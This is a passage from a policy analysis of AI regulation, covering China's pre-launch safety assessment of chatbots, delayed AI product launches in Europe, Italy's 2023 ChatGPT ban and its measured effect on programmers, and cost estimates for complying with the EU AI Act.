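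The limit on over-refusal also has a political use. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system and its "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't avoid criticism by having its chatbot decline the whole subject. The chatbot has to answer without harming the national image. The 2024 text also told developers to steer conversations towards "positive" content.

However, the list of 31 risks does not mention malware or biological weapons, the focus of CAISI's voluntary testing in the United States. TC260 told developers in 2024 to watch for both but set no test for them. A Chinese service could pass with a model that gives hackers real help, so passing the assessment is weak evidence that a model is safe from these dangers.

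### What censorship does to answers

The 90% pass mark applies to the model's own output, before any filtering. Developers therefore have to train the required behaviour into the model. If they publish the same weights, people who download them abroad get that behaviour too, but not the keyword filters or the staff who monitor conversations, which are part of the Chinese service.

Researchers could measure this effect fairly cleanly by putting the same questions to a Chinese chatbot, to the downloaded weights of the same model, and to a copy retrained to discuss politics freely. Differences between the first two would come mostly from the filters, and differences between the last two mostly from the training. Questions about programming or medicine would be the most useful for judging product quality, because they would show whether political training harms answers unrelated to politics.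 The experiments on the alignment tax suggest the loss could be anywhere from trivial to serious, depending on how the developer trains the refusals.

Even a large loss wouldn't all be due to the assessment. The 2024 text takes its categories of "illegal and unhealthy information" from China's existing rules for internet content, so Chinese chatbots would have had to avoid this material anyway, and the authorities could have punished companies after launch. The 2023 requirement added a check before launch. Its effect is the difference between a censored product with that check and a censored product without it, which is probably much smaller than the difference between a censored product and an uncensored one.

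### How many services have got through

The regulator publishes running totals of registered generative AI services. The latest is in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The financial news outlet Yicai reported the previous two in *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Services filed nationally | Added in two months | Apps registered locally | Added in two months |
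|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 30 | 988 | 120 | 598 | 68 |
| August 31 | 1,112 | 124 | 731 | 133 |
| October 31 | 1,245 | 133 | 955 | 224 |

These figures imply that the regulator had accepted 868 services by the end of April 2026, an average of about 27 a month since the rules took effect. From May to October it accepted about 63 a month. Local registrations grew even faster, which suggests that many companies now build on models that other companies have already taken through the assessment.

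The duty clearly hasn't closed the market, but the totals include only the services that succeeded. They leave out companies that gave up, were turned away or never applied, and they give no application dates, so we can't work out from them how long a filing takes. One more number would allow a rough estimate. In a queue of fairly steady length, the average wait is

$$W = \frac{L}{\lambda},$$

where $L$ is the number of applications waiting and $\lambda$ is the number completed each month. At 63 a month, a queue of 200 would mean a wait of about three months, and a queue of 60 would mean about one. (Both queue lengths are invented.)

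### Apple's two-year wait

The clearest case of a late product is a foreign one, Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for Apple's devices. It first appeared with version 18.1 of the iPhone's software, but not in China. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Apple planned to launch it there in December 2026, after two years of regulatory delays. The Chinese release would lack the new AI version of the Siri assistant and the Image Playground picture generator, and its tools for generating text would be limited.

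The safety assessment was only one of several requirements that delayed Apple. China restricts foreign AI technology, so Apple had to find Chinese partners, Alibaba and Baidu. The internet regulator announced the filing of Apple's service on July 15, 2026. Apple then needed permits from the industry ministry to add Alibaba's models to iPhones, and it received the permits only in the autumn. Developers in China could try some features from November 3, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27.3 Beta Brings Apple Intelligence to China* (2026).

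At least four and a half months of the delay therefore came after the filing, so the assessment can't explain them. How much of the earlier delay it explains depends on when Apple chose its partners and when it applied. Apple may also have had to change the product, because the 2025 standard requires services that run on a phone to screen their output with tools such as keyword lists and to keep safety logs.

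Sina's *苹果Apple智能完成备案* (2026) lists seven phone makers whose on-device services appeared in the same announcement, two of them foreign (Apple and Samsung) and five Chinese (Huawei, Oppo, Vivo, Xiaomi and ZTE). If they all applied at about the same time, they all waited equally long, so it isn't obvious that the regulator made Apple wait for this step because it was foreign. The restriction on foreign models, however, affected Apple and not Huawei. It protects Chinese suppliers whether or not it makes anybody safer, so Apple's two years are a poor estimate of how long a safety assessment delays a launch.

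### Did the duty slow China down?

The most capable open-weight models of 2026, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. Their developers have worked under the assessment duty for three years, and some of the companies that compete at this level, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, helped draft the 2025 standard. These models are good evidence against the strongest form of the critics' claim, that a country can't make rapid progress in AI if it requires companies to pass an assessment before launch.

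Chinese developers' lead in open-weight models is only weak evidence that the assessment duty did not hold them back. The rules exempt research, and publishing a model's weights is not the same as running a public chatbot, so this achievement falls mostly outside the rules. The developers also had state support and many skilled engineers, and they learned from American models, in some cases by training on their answers. They also faced little competition from the top American companies, which mostly keep their best weights private. The best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones, and the duty might account for some of that gap or none of it.

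In the economic model described earlier, a legal minimum changes nothing if firms would have met it anyway. Companies helped draft this standard and are unlikely to have proposed pass marks far beyond their reach, so the general safety requirements may be close to what they would have done voluntarily. The political requirements probably go further, because few customers would pay for them.

Researchers could test whether the duty delays public services if they knew, for each large Chinese model, when the developer published the weights, offered the model to businesses, applied to file a public service and opened that service. If public chatbots regularly open weeks after the exempt versions of the same models, and the gap shrinks when the regulator works faster, the duty is delaying the chatbots. If all the versions appear together, the duty causes little delay.

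Researchers could also compare local offices, because companies apply through the office where they are based. If Shanghai's office handles applications faster than Guangdong's, for example, similar apps should reach users sooner in Shanghai, and the difference would be a reasonable estimate of the delay the slower office adds. Neither comparison would isolate the effects of state support and talent on the models themselves. To do that, researchers would have to compare developers that faced the same assessment but received different amounts of help.

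## AI models that reached Europe late or not at all

Unlike Chinese law, European law did not require developers to get a chatbot approved before launch, yet several well-known AI products reached Europe months after their US launch. Fortune (2025) blamed regulation for the late arrival of Google's Gemini, Meta's AI assistant, Microsoft's Copilot, Apple's AI features and OpenAI's video generator, Sora. A list of late products doesn't show how many others arrived on time. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, counted both late and on-time products in a study published in June 2026.

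### What GovAI counted

GovAI researchers collected 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They counted a release as delayed if it reached the EU or the UK later than the United States, or not at all. They searched public sources for the most likely main cause of each delay.

Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 27). These add up to the 68 cases that GovAI reports, so a model delayed or withheld in both places apparently counts twice. The researchers attribute 56 of the cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as too little computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. The remaining three fit neither group.

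The 11% figure counts a minor model that arrived slightly late the same as a major one that never arrived. The record is much better for the best models. Britain never waited for the model that led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a ranking of models by overall ability. The EU waited once, for 71 days in spring 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus led the index but its web app wasn't available there.

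European companies could build on Claude 3 Opus from its first day through Anthropic's developer interface. Consumers in the EU had to wait because Anthropic had not yet launched its chatbot there. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) dates that launch to May 2024. Privacy law may explain the delay, but so may the ordinary work of entering a new market.

A 71-day wait would matter more now, because the length of task that the best models can handle grows about 1.6-fold in that time at the pace METR measured in November 2026. But GovAI found that delays had become rarer, with none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. It suggests this happened because companies had become more commercial, with better legal departments and more to gain from selling everywhere, and because regulators had explained how privacy law applies to language models. European access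 to some models remained limited in 2026 because developers gave them only to selected organisations. GovAI thinks that American national security policy, which also took Fable 5 off the market, may now be a bigger obstacle for Europeans than regulation.

### Privacy law and the AI Act

The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, above all the GDPR's restrictions on training with personal data. A company needs a legal basis for using such data, and text copied from the web contains many names and private details. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced greater barriers than text models. For example, ActuIA reports that Meta held back the versions of Llama 3 that process images as well as text.

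The GDPR protects people from misuse of their data, which is a kind of safety, but the EU adopted it years before ChatGPT existed. Delays under the GDPR are therefore weak evidence about the effects of rules on dangerous capabilities, testing or disclosure. The AI Act contains such rules, and GovAI found no strong evidence that it had delayed anything.

This evidence gives the AI Act only limited support. The act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, so they cover only the last ten months of an eight-year dataset, and the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that enforcement could create barriers later. The clean record of early 2026 suggests that developers could work under the duties before the Commission could fine them for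 breaches.

The comparison with Britain is more informative, because Britain kept the GDPR almost unchanged when it left the EU. The EU still had about 14 more delays than Britain, which suggests that the wording of the law was not the whole problem. GovAI attributes the difference to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify what it meant for language models. This fits Vinals Musquera and Brennen's view that uncertainty discourages companies more than rules do. But Britain also differs in other ways. It has one main language, English, which these companies launch in first, and the EU's newer technology laws don't apply there.

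Public sources on the cause of a delay often rely on the company's own explanation. Still, at least 23 of the 56 cases attributed to regulation would have to be wrong before regulation accounted for fewer than half of the 68 cases. An error that large is possible, but only if the companies routinely misled the public.

Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, the highest rates of the four companies. All four face the same law, so the difference must come from something about Meta. It may face more legal risk because it owns Facebook and Instagram and wants to train on users' posts. It may also be more willing to withhold a product in protest.

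John Lidiard, a GovAI researcher, concluded that European regulation led companies to "sometimes delay model releases" and that policymakers should take this into account when writing rules. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, reports that the European Parliament is considering changes that would make the data rules easier for AI developers to work with. She also warns that a review of copyright law could create a new barrier if the EU applies the result too rigidly.

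### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT while neighbouring countries kept access, creating a rare natural experiment. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a huge scale to train its models. It also complained that OpenAI didn't tell people how it used their data, that ChatGPT made false statements about real people, and that nothing stopped young children from using it.

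Later that month the Garante set out its conditions for lifting the ban. OpenAI had to explain its data use to users and non-users, and to justify training on the basis of consent or "legitimate interest" instead of its contract with users. It had to let people object to the use of their data and have false statements about them corrected or erased. It also had to start asking users their age immediately and plan a proper age check.

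OpenAI restored the service on April 28. It had published a fuller notice, added a form that let Europeans opt out of having their data used for training, and made Italian users confirm that they were adults or had a parent's consent. It offered to delete false statements but said it couldn't yet correct them.

Economists used the ban to estimate what ChatGPT was worth to programmers, whose work on the code-hosting site GitHub is public and carries a time stamp. They compared the change in Italy ($I$) with the change in similar countries ($C$):

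$$\text{effect} = (I_{\text{during}} - I_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{during}} - C_{\text{before}}).$$

For example, if the share of programmers active on a given day fell from 24% to 22% in Italy and from 24% to 23% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be a drop of one percentage point. Subtracting the change elsewhere removes influences that all the countries shared, such as the approach of Easter.

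Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied over 8,000 GitHub users and found that Italians' output, measured by releases (the finished versions of programs that developers publish), fell by about 50% for two business days and then recovered. Releases are rare, so this was a drop of 1.2 percentage points from a base of 2.4%. It appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of their activity showed no significant change.

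The same paper shows that Italians quickly looked for ways around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day. Use of Tor bridges, which also hide a user's location but are harder to block, rose by about 9% over the week.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covers more than 36,000 users. It reports no significant effect on overall output in the four working days after the ban, whereas the earlier paper had reported a large loss. Italians did close about a third fewer *issues* (reported bugs and requests). But less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two business days, and project owners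 accepted more of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky favour the explanation that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that they were slow to recognise.

Bonabi and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. Productivity fell by 6.4% during the ban. Among the newest quarter of users, it fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered a month after ChatGPT returned. More experienced users showed no significant change.

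Bonabi and colleagues think that a few days are too short to show the effect. That can't be the whole explanation, because they found a similar overall loss when they looked only at the first week. The difference in how the two teams measured output probably matters too. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a user did anything on a given day, so a programmer who made two contributions instead of six looked unaffected. Bonabi and colleagues counted contributions, which is a better way to detect a slowdown, though it doesn't show whether the missing code was any good.

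It is harder to accept their conclusion that access to ChatGPT increases knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, by 9.6%. This activity did not fall significantly during the ban. It rose above its pre-ban level afterwards, but Italians had ChatGPT before the ban too, so access alone can't explain the rise.

The two teams also disagree about which other chatbots Italians could use during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Bard, Google's first chatbot, remained accessible. Bonabi and colleagues reply that neither had reached Europe, where Bard arrived only in July 2023. If they are right, earlier delays made the ban more disruptive by leaving Italians with fewer substitutes. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool for completing code, kept working throughout the ban.

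A 6.4% loss over four weeks comes to about one and a quarter working days per developer. A watertight ban would probably have caused a larger loss, because some developers used VPNs to get around this one. The loss also came from suddenly removing a tool that developers had built into their work, and a launch delay doesn't cause that kind of interruption.

### Apple, Google and competition law

Some of the best-known delays involve features rather than language-model releases, and they happened for different reasons. The table shows when five products reached the public in each place.

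| Product | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | March 2023 | March 2023 | July 2023 |
| Claude web app with Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | March 2024 | May 2024 |
| Google's AI Overviews | May 2024 | August 2024 | March 2025, in some countries |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | October 2024, in US English | March 2025 |
| Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | February 2025 |

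Sora was late in Britain too, so a law that exists only in the EU can't be the full explanation. The delay to AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results, is harder to interpret. Possible causes include the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law that forbids Google from favouring its own services in search, and publishers' objections to summaries that draw on their articles. Ireland didn't get the summaries until March 2025 even though people there search in English, which points to EU law rather than language. But Switzerland, which is outside the EU, got them at the same time, which suggests that Google was launching region by region.

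Apple cited the DMA when it held back Apple Intelligence in Europe in 2024, and again in June 2026 when it held back Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant. The law requires Apple to let rival products work with iPhones and iPads on equal terms with its own. Stan (2026) points out in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that this time Apple gave no date. The new iPhone software came out on September 14, 2026.

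Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) argues that the Commission's reading of the law would give any AI assistant nearly unlimited access to a user's device, letting it read messages, make purchases and operate other apps. Attackers can hijack such assistants to steal passwords or photos. Apple proposed giving rival assistants the same abilities more safely through an intermediary called Trusted System Agent. It wanted 18 months to introduce the intermediary while Siri AI was already on sale, but the Commission refused.

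Siri AI did go ahead on Macs in the EU, and Apple had also allowed Apple Intelligence on European Macs in 2024. The GDPR covers Macs and iPhones equally, while the DMA's duties cover only the iPhone and iPad operating systems. Competition law therefore explains Apple's delays much better than privacy law does. Apple argues against complying with the competition requirement on safety grounds.

### Delay as a way to press regulators

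Critics suspect that companies withhold products to turn customers against the rules. When Apple held back Apple Intelligence in 2024, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took the decision as an open admission that the company was avoiding competition. *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that Apple had not looked for a way to comply and had "simply made a request" for an exemption of at least 18 months. He argued that other assistants would not have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users during that time.

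Apple replies that it offered several solutions and wants to sell the feature in Europe, but can't do so safely on the Commission's terms. The commentary that quotes Regnier finds both sides somewhat unconvincing. It points out that Macs already let outside software do much of what Apple calls too dangerous on a phone, yet Apple launched Siri AI on Macs anyway. Apple could answer that people keep more private information on their phones, but that is a difference of degree.

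A delay costs the company sales, so a pure bluff would be expensive, though less so if the feature is free and people will buy the phone anyway. The 2024 delay partly supports the critics. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones five months after the American launch even though the DMA had not changed, so the law had not made a launch impossible. But the European release also added support for French, German, Italian and Spanish, which may have taken most of those months.

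A company can delay a product out of legal caution and also use the delay to pressure regulators. While it waits for a rule to become clear, it has a strong incentive to blame the rule publicly, so even an honest statement is poor evidence of how long a delay the law required.

### What Europeans got for the wait

Some delays led to specific privacy protections. After Italy banned ChatGPT, OpenAI added an opt-out form, a fuller privacy notice and an age question. Google postponed Bard's European launch after Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information, and then added clearer explanations and more user controls. In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train on Europeans' public posts. When it went ahead a year later, it gave people longer notice and a simpler objection form.

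These changes didn't make the chatbots more accurate or more capable, and some were weak. For example, a child could get past ChatGPT's age question by clicking a button. Three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI also let users everywhere turn off their chat history, which kept new conversations out of training. If the Garante prompted that change, Americans benefited from it without losing access to ChatGPT, but OpenAI may have planned it anyway.

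The opt-out form and the right to object are more substantial, and they also help people who never use a chatbot but whose names and posts are in the training data. A comparison of what users gained and lost leaves these people out. It is still unsettled whether OpenAI had a legal basis for its training. ActuIA reports that the substance of the case remains open, and that the Garante lost jurisdiction over the company in February 2024 under the GDPR's rule that a single national regulator handles each cross-border case.

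Four weeks without ChatGPT seems a fairly small sacrifice for lasting protections, especially as many Italians got around the ban. Europeans have benefited much less from the delay of Siri AI. The DMA is supposed to let them choose freely among assistants on their phones, but Apple said in June that none of its engineers were working on opening Siri AI's abilities to competitors.

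## The cost of complying with the EU AI Act

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model, so the Act's critics rely mostly on estimates of its compliance cost, which is the money, staff and time a company spends to meet a rule and prove it has done so. The best-known estimate is €31 billion over five years, while another is under 1.5% of the investment in a model. Both estimates use figures from the same study.

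### What the Act requires

The Act's heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. Some are stand-alone tools for uses the Act lists, such as assessing students, screening job applicants or scoring credit. Others are products, or safety parts of products, that EU safety law already covers, such as toys and medical devices. The provider (the company that develops the system or puts it on the market) must manage its risks, check its training data, keep records, inform users, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure. The provider also needs a *quality management system*, a set of written procedures and responsibilities for designing, testing and monitoring its products. Before it is sold, the system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the rules. Companies that only use high-risk systems, called deployers, have lighter duties.

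Makers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

### Where the 17% came from

In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost of complying with five requirements from a 2020 European Commission white paper, since the Act did not yet exist. The Commission, which wanted the law, paid for the study. The team came from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies.

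Renda and colleagues imagined an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They estimated that each year its provider would spend €2,763 on the training data requirement, €4,390 on records, €3,627 on information for users, €7,764 on human oversight, and €10,733 on robustness and accuracy. That makes €29,277, and

$$\frac{29{,}277}{170{,}000} = 17.2\%.$$

About €11,000 of this is for 343 hours of staff time at €32 an hour, a rate that most experts at the team's workshop considered too low for AI specialists. Most of the rest pays for a fifth of a data scientist's time and some security testing. The 17% compares a yearly cost with a one-off cost, so it isn't a share of any real company budget.

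Companies would do some of this work without a law. Renda and colleagues assumed this would save the IT industry half the cost, and other industries less at first, though they would mostly catch up by 2025. The average assumed saving for 2025 was 36%, which reduced the estimated cost per system to €18,629, or 11%. They based these savings on how much data each industry uses, which is only a rough guide to how many of the required checks it already performs.

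To get from one system to the whole economy, they in effect calculated

$$C = 0.172 \times I \times (1-b) \times h,$$

where $I$ is AI investment, $b$ is the share of the work that companies do anyway, and $h$ is the share of systems that are high-risk. For 2025 they used a high forecast of €66.3 billion for EU investment, with $b = 0.364$ and $h = 0.1$. The result is about €726 million.

Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, predicted that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Haataja and Bryson, who reviewed both sides' figures, call the center a "high-profile US lobbyist". CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) argues that Mueller probably applied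 the 17% to all AI investment, as if every system were high-risk and no company already did any of the required work. Adding up the yearly figures from the Commission's study supports this explanation.

| Assumptions | Cost to the EU, 2021 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Every AI system, no allowance for existing practice, high investment forecast | €31.3 billion |
| The same, with existing practice subtracted | €24.2 billion |
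| The same, with only 10% of systems high-risk | €2.4 billion |
| The same, with the low investment forecast | €1.0 billion |

The cost estimate depends most on the share of AI systems that are high-risk. Mueller counted whole sectors, such as education and health, that make up about 35% of the economy. The Act covers only particular uses within them, for example software that decides who gets into a university. Even if 35% of AI systems were high-risk, the second row of the table would give only €8.5 billion. The 10% is also an assumption, as CEPS acknowledged, and the Commission expected 5% to 15%.

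In the end, none of the high-risk duties applied during those five years. Companies may have spent money preparing for them, but neither calculation measures that.

### €400,000 for one product

The quality management system is a separate expense. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set it up and take one product through the assessment, plus €71,400 a year afterwards. These figures come largely from one person, Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees that launches a single medical device. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the workshop thought the figures realistic. Most of the yearly cost is the salary of one full-time employee, again at €32 an hour.

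In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller warned that a typical small or medium-sized company deploying a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. CEPS replied that this was not its number, and that Mueller had probably added a year's upkeep to the highest set-up cost. But Renda and colleagues had already done the same addition and reported a first-year total of €264,400 to €401,450. Mueller's figure is therefore accurate as the top of a range. It doesn't describe a typical company, because deployers don't need a quality management system, and a provider that already has one would pay only €117,750 to €174,800 to upgrade it and get one product approved.

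Commission staff left the cost of a quality management system out of the official impact assessment. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), they reasoned that most companies making AI systems already have one, so counting the cost would be "misleading". That assumption is plausible for established makers of medical devices but much less so for software start-ups. Experts told Renda and colleagues that new rules for medical devices were leading many software-only companies to certify a quality management system for the first time.

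Suppose a company has no such system and sells one high-risk product for five years. It pays between

$$193{,}000 + 5 \times 71{,}400 = 550{,}000 \quad\text{and}\quad 330{,}050 + 5 \times 71{,}400 = 687{,}050$$

euros. Only €13,000 to €37,500 of this is for the product's own documents and their review. The company pays the rest, €537,000 to €649,550, however many products it sells. With $N$ products, the cost of each is

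$$\frac{F}{N} + v,$$

where $F$ is the shared cost and $v$ is the cost specific to one product.

| High-risk products | Total over five years | Cost per product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €550,000 to €687,000 | €550,000 to €687,000 |
| 3 | €576,000 to €762,000 | €192,000 to €254,000 |
| 10 | €667,000 to €1,025,000 | €67,000 to €102,000 |

This estimate assumes that one employee can look after ten products, which is probably optimistic. It also leaves out the cost of outside lawyers, sales lost while a company waits for its certificate, and the €29,277 a year for meeting the five requirements. However, the final Act lets providers of most stand-alone high-risk tools assess their own tools. Without the outside audits and reviews, the bill for one product would fall by roughly €113,000 to €150,000.

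Compliance costs small companies more relative to their size, partly because they have fewer products and employees to spread the cost over. Renda and colleagues treat all of the upkeep cost and about half of the set-up cost as the same for a company of any size. By their formula, a company with ten employees would pay about €177,000 to €252,000 in the first year, or at least €17,000 per employee. A company with 100 employees would pay at most about €4,000 per employee.

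Some interviewees said they might avoid regulated products altogether. That would lower the Act's apparent cost in all these calculations, because unbuilt products have no compliance costs.

### General-purpose models

Compliance costs appear small relative to what developers spend on a large general-purpose model. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates them at 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in a model, depending on how much computation its training takes. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, published the figures as negotiators approached their final round of talks on the Act and used them to argue for stricter rules.

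| Calculations used in training | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| About 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The compliance cost covers five employees who test the model for at least three months, an outside evaluation, and a flat €360,000 for documents and a quality management system. Of that €360,000, €330,000 comes from the Commission's study and excludes yearly upkeep. The most alarming claim about small companies and the most reassuring one about large companies therefore both rely on the same Philips expert's figures. The percentages differ so much mainly because a model like GPT-4 costs thousands of times as much as a €170,000 system.

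The Future Society also counts the full price of the chips as investment in a single model, although a developer can reuse them for the next one. This lowers compliance costs as a percentage of investment, but even if all hardware were excluded, the figure for GPT-4 would be only about 2.4%.

A bigger weakness is that The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with a draft article from the European Parliament, not the final Act. It also left out the cost of a late launch. Its main conclusion probably still holds for the developers in the table, since compliance would have to cost many times more before it mattered to a company investing hundreds of millions.

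### What companies say

Companies' accounts cover some of what the cost models leave out. For *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) held 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association, an industry group, supported it and gave the researchers access to its networks. The researchers chose companies and civil society groups for their range of views, so the interviews show what kinds of problems exist but not how common they are.

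Most participants supported the Act's aims, but some companies avoided high-risk products, and others reported longer development times or customers who were afraid to adopt AI. A small legal technology company said it now had to add a round of compliance and legal review during development. A start-up's chief executive said a company making high-risk devices has to employ a regulatory officer from its first day.

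The digital bank N26 estimated that about 90% of the conformity assessment repeats what German banking rules already require. This supports subtracting existing practice from the cost, as Renda and colleagues did. But N26 complained that it would have to document the same work twice, so overlapping rules don't save a company the whole expense. Maria Zerhusen of Empion, which makes recruitment software, said her company had always considered such documentation part of good engineering. She also thought companies preparing early were at a disadvantage, because others were ignoring a law that nobody yet enforced.

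The App Association, a trade group for small technology companies that Apple helps fund, commissioned surveys of more than 1,000 such companies in the EU, Britain and the United States. Among European developers, 58% said regulation had delayed their launches, and more than a third had removed or downgraded features to comply. Jones (2025), in *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, adds that these changes were largely due to data handling and safety checks, and that 60% of developers had made no such changes.

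These answers are weak evidence about the AI Act in particular. The survey combines the EU with Britain, where the Act isn't law, and the association also blames privacy and competition rules. The Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply. In the United States, which has no comparable federal law, 44% of developers also reported delays from regulation, so the transatlantic difference is only 14 percentage points. The survey also doesn't show whether the products got worse. Removing a feature may hurt customers who liked it, but it may help them if the feature mishandled their data.

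The App Association's estimate of financial losses contains an error. It claims that delays cost each European company $109,000 to $375,000 a year on average, mostly in savings that companies miss while they wait for new AI models. To calculate these savings, it multiplies a typical company's operating expenses of $1.75 million by

$$0.85 \times 0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.70 = 0.1785,$$

which gives about $313,000 for a 12-month delay. The 0.85 is the share of companies that save money by using AI. The formula never includes how much they save, which according to the same survey is typically 8.9% of costs, or about $156,000. A company can't lose $313,000 by waiting for part of a benefit worth $156,000. Including the 8.9% reduces the loss to about $28,000.

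### Do EU rules reduce research?

If regulation held European technology back severely, we might expect to see it in research spending. Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a discussion paper from the London School of Economics, looked at 33 countries from 2005 to 2023. They asked what explains the gap between the EU and the United States in research intensity, meaning spending on research and development as a share of GDP. Regulation accounted for about 2% of the gap, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.0% to 9.7%. Fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research funding each accounted for between a third and a half. (The shares add up to more than 100% because the factors overlap.)

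Tomić and Dragičević are academics with no obvious commercial stake in the Act, but their paper is weak evidence about it. They measured regulation with an OECD index that covers product market rules in general, not the burden of AI rules. Their data on research spending end in 2023, before the Act became law.

Tomić and Dragičević compared patents before and after the Commission proposed the Act in 2021. AI patents grew by 98% in the EU and by 79% in the United States. However, the comparison has only one year of data after the proposal, and the EU was subsidising AI research and chips at the time. Tomić and Dragičević say they can't separate the effects of regulation from those of the subsidies.

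Their best test concerns the GDPR, which came without a matching subsidy programme. European privacy patents grew by 23% after it took effect, compared with 47% in the United States. Among patents with applicants or inventors from several countries, which they treat as higher in quality, growth was faster in Europe (71%) than in the United States (44%). This is some evidence against the claim that the GDPR stifled privacy research. It doesn't show that the AI Act will be harmless to companies that sell AI products, which may do no patentable research.

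### The postponement of 2026

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit tools, were due to start in August 2026. Amendments that the European Parliament approved on June 16, 2026 move that date to December 2, 2027. They also move the date for high-risk AI in products that safety law already covers from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

The law firm Morgan Lewis's *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) gives late technical standards as the main reason for the delays. The Act requires a system to be accurate and robust, for example, but largely leaves European standards bodies to work out how a company can show this. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law. Many of these standards were not due until late 2026, so companies would have had to comply before they knew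 what would count as compliance. Vinals Musquera and Brennen warn about this kind of uncertainty.

Missing standards also make the cost estimates less reliable. The auditors Renda and colleagues consulted found it hard to price an assessment without defined tests, and many of the standards that should define those tests were still unfinished in June 2026.

The amendments reduce some costs directly by extending the simplified rules for small businesses to companies with up to 750 employees and leaving AI in machinery mainly to existing machinery law. Makers of medical devices asked for similar treatment but didn't get it. Morgan Lewis advises companies to treat the changes mostly as extra time to comply, because the duties remain largely the same.

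The postponement also means that nobody can yet observe whether the high-risk duties improve products. Companies have spent money preparing, but no provider has had to meet the duties, so there are no before-and-after error rates or accident figures. The duties will apply to stand-alone tools eight months before they apply to AI in regulated products, so researchers will be able to compare the two. If complaints and errors fall only among the stand-alone tools during that time, the Act will be a likely cause. But companies that improve their products before the duties apply to them will make the effect look smaller than it is.

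### Who should bear the duty?

The Act places duties on both the makers of general-purpose models and the companies that turn those models into high-risk products. Two theoretical papers suggest that how duties are divided between these groups matters as much as how strict the rules are.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), by Laufer and colleagues, models a developer that sets an AI system's initial safety and performance, and a specialist that adapts the system for a particular use. The two agree in advance how to share the revenue. In this model, a weak safety rule that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe.

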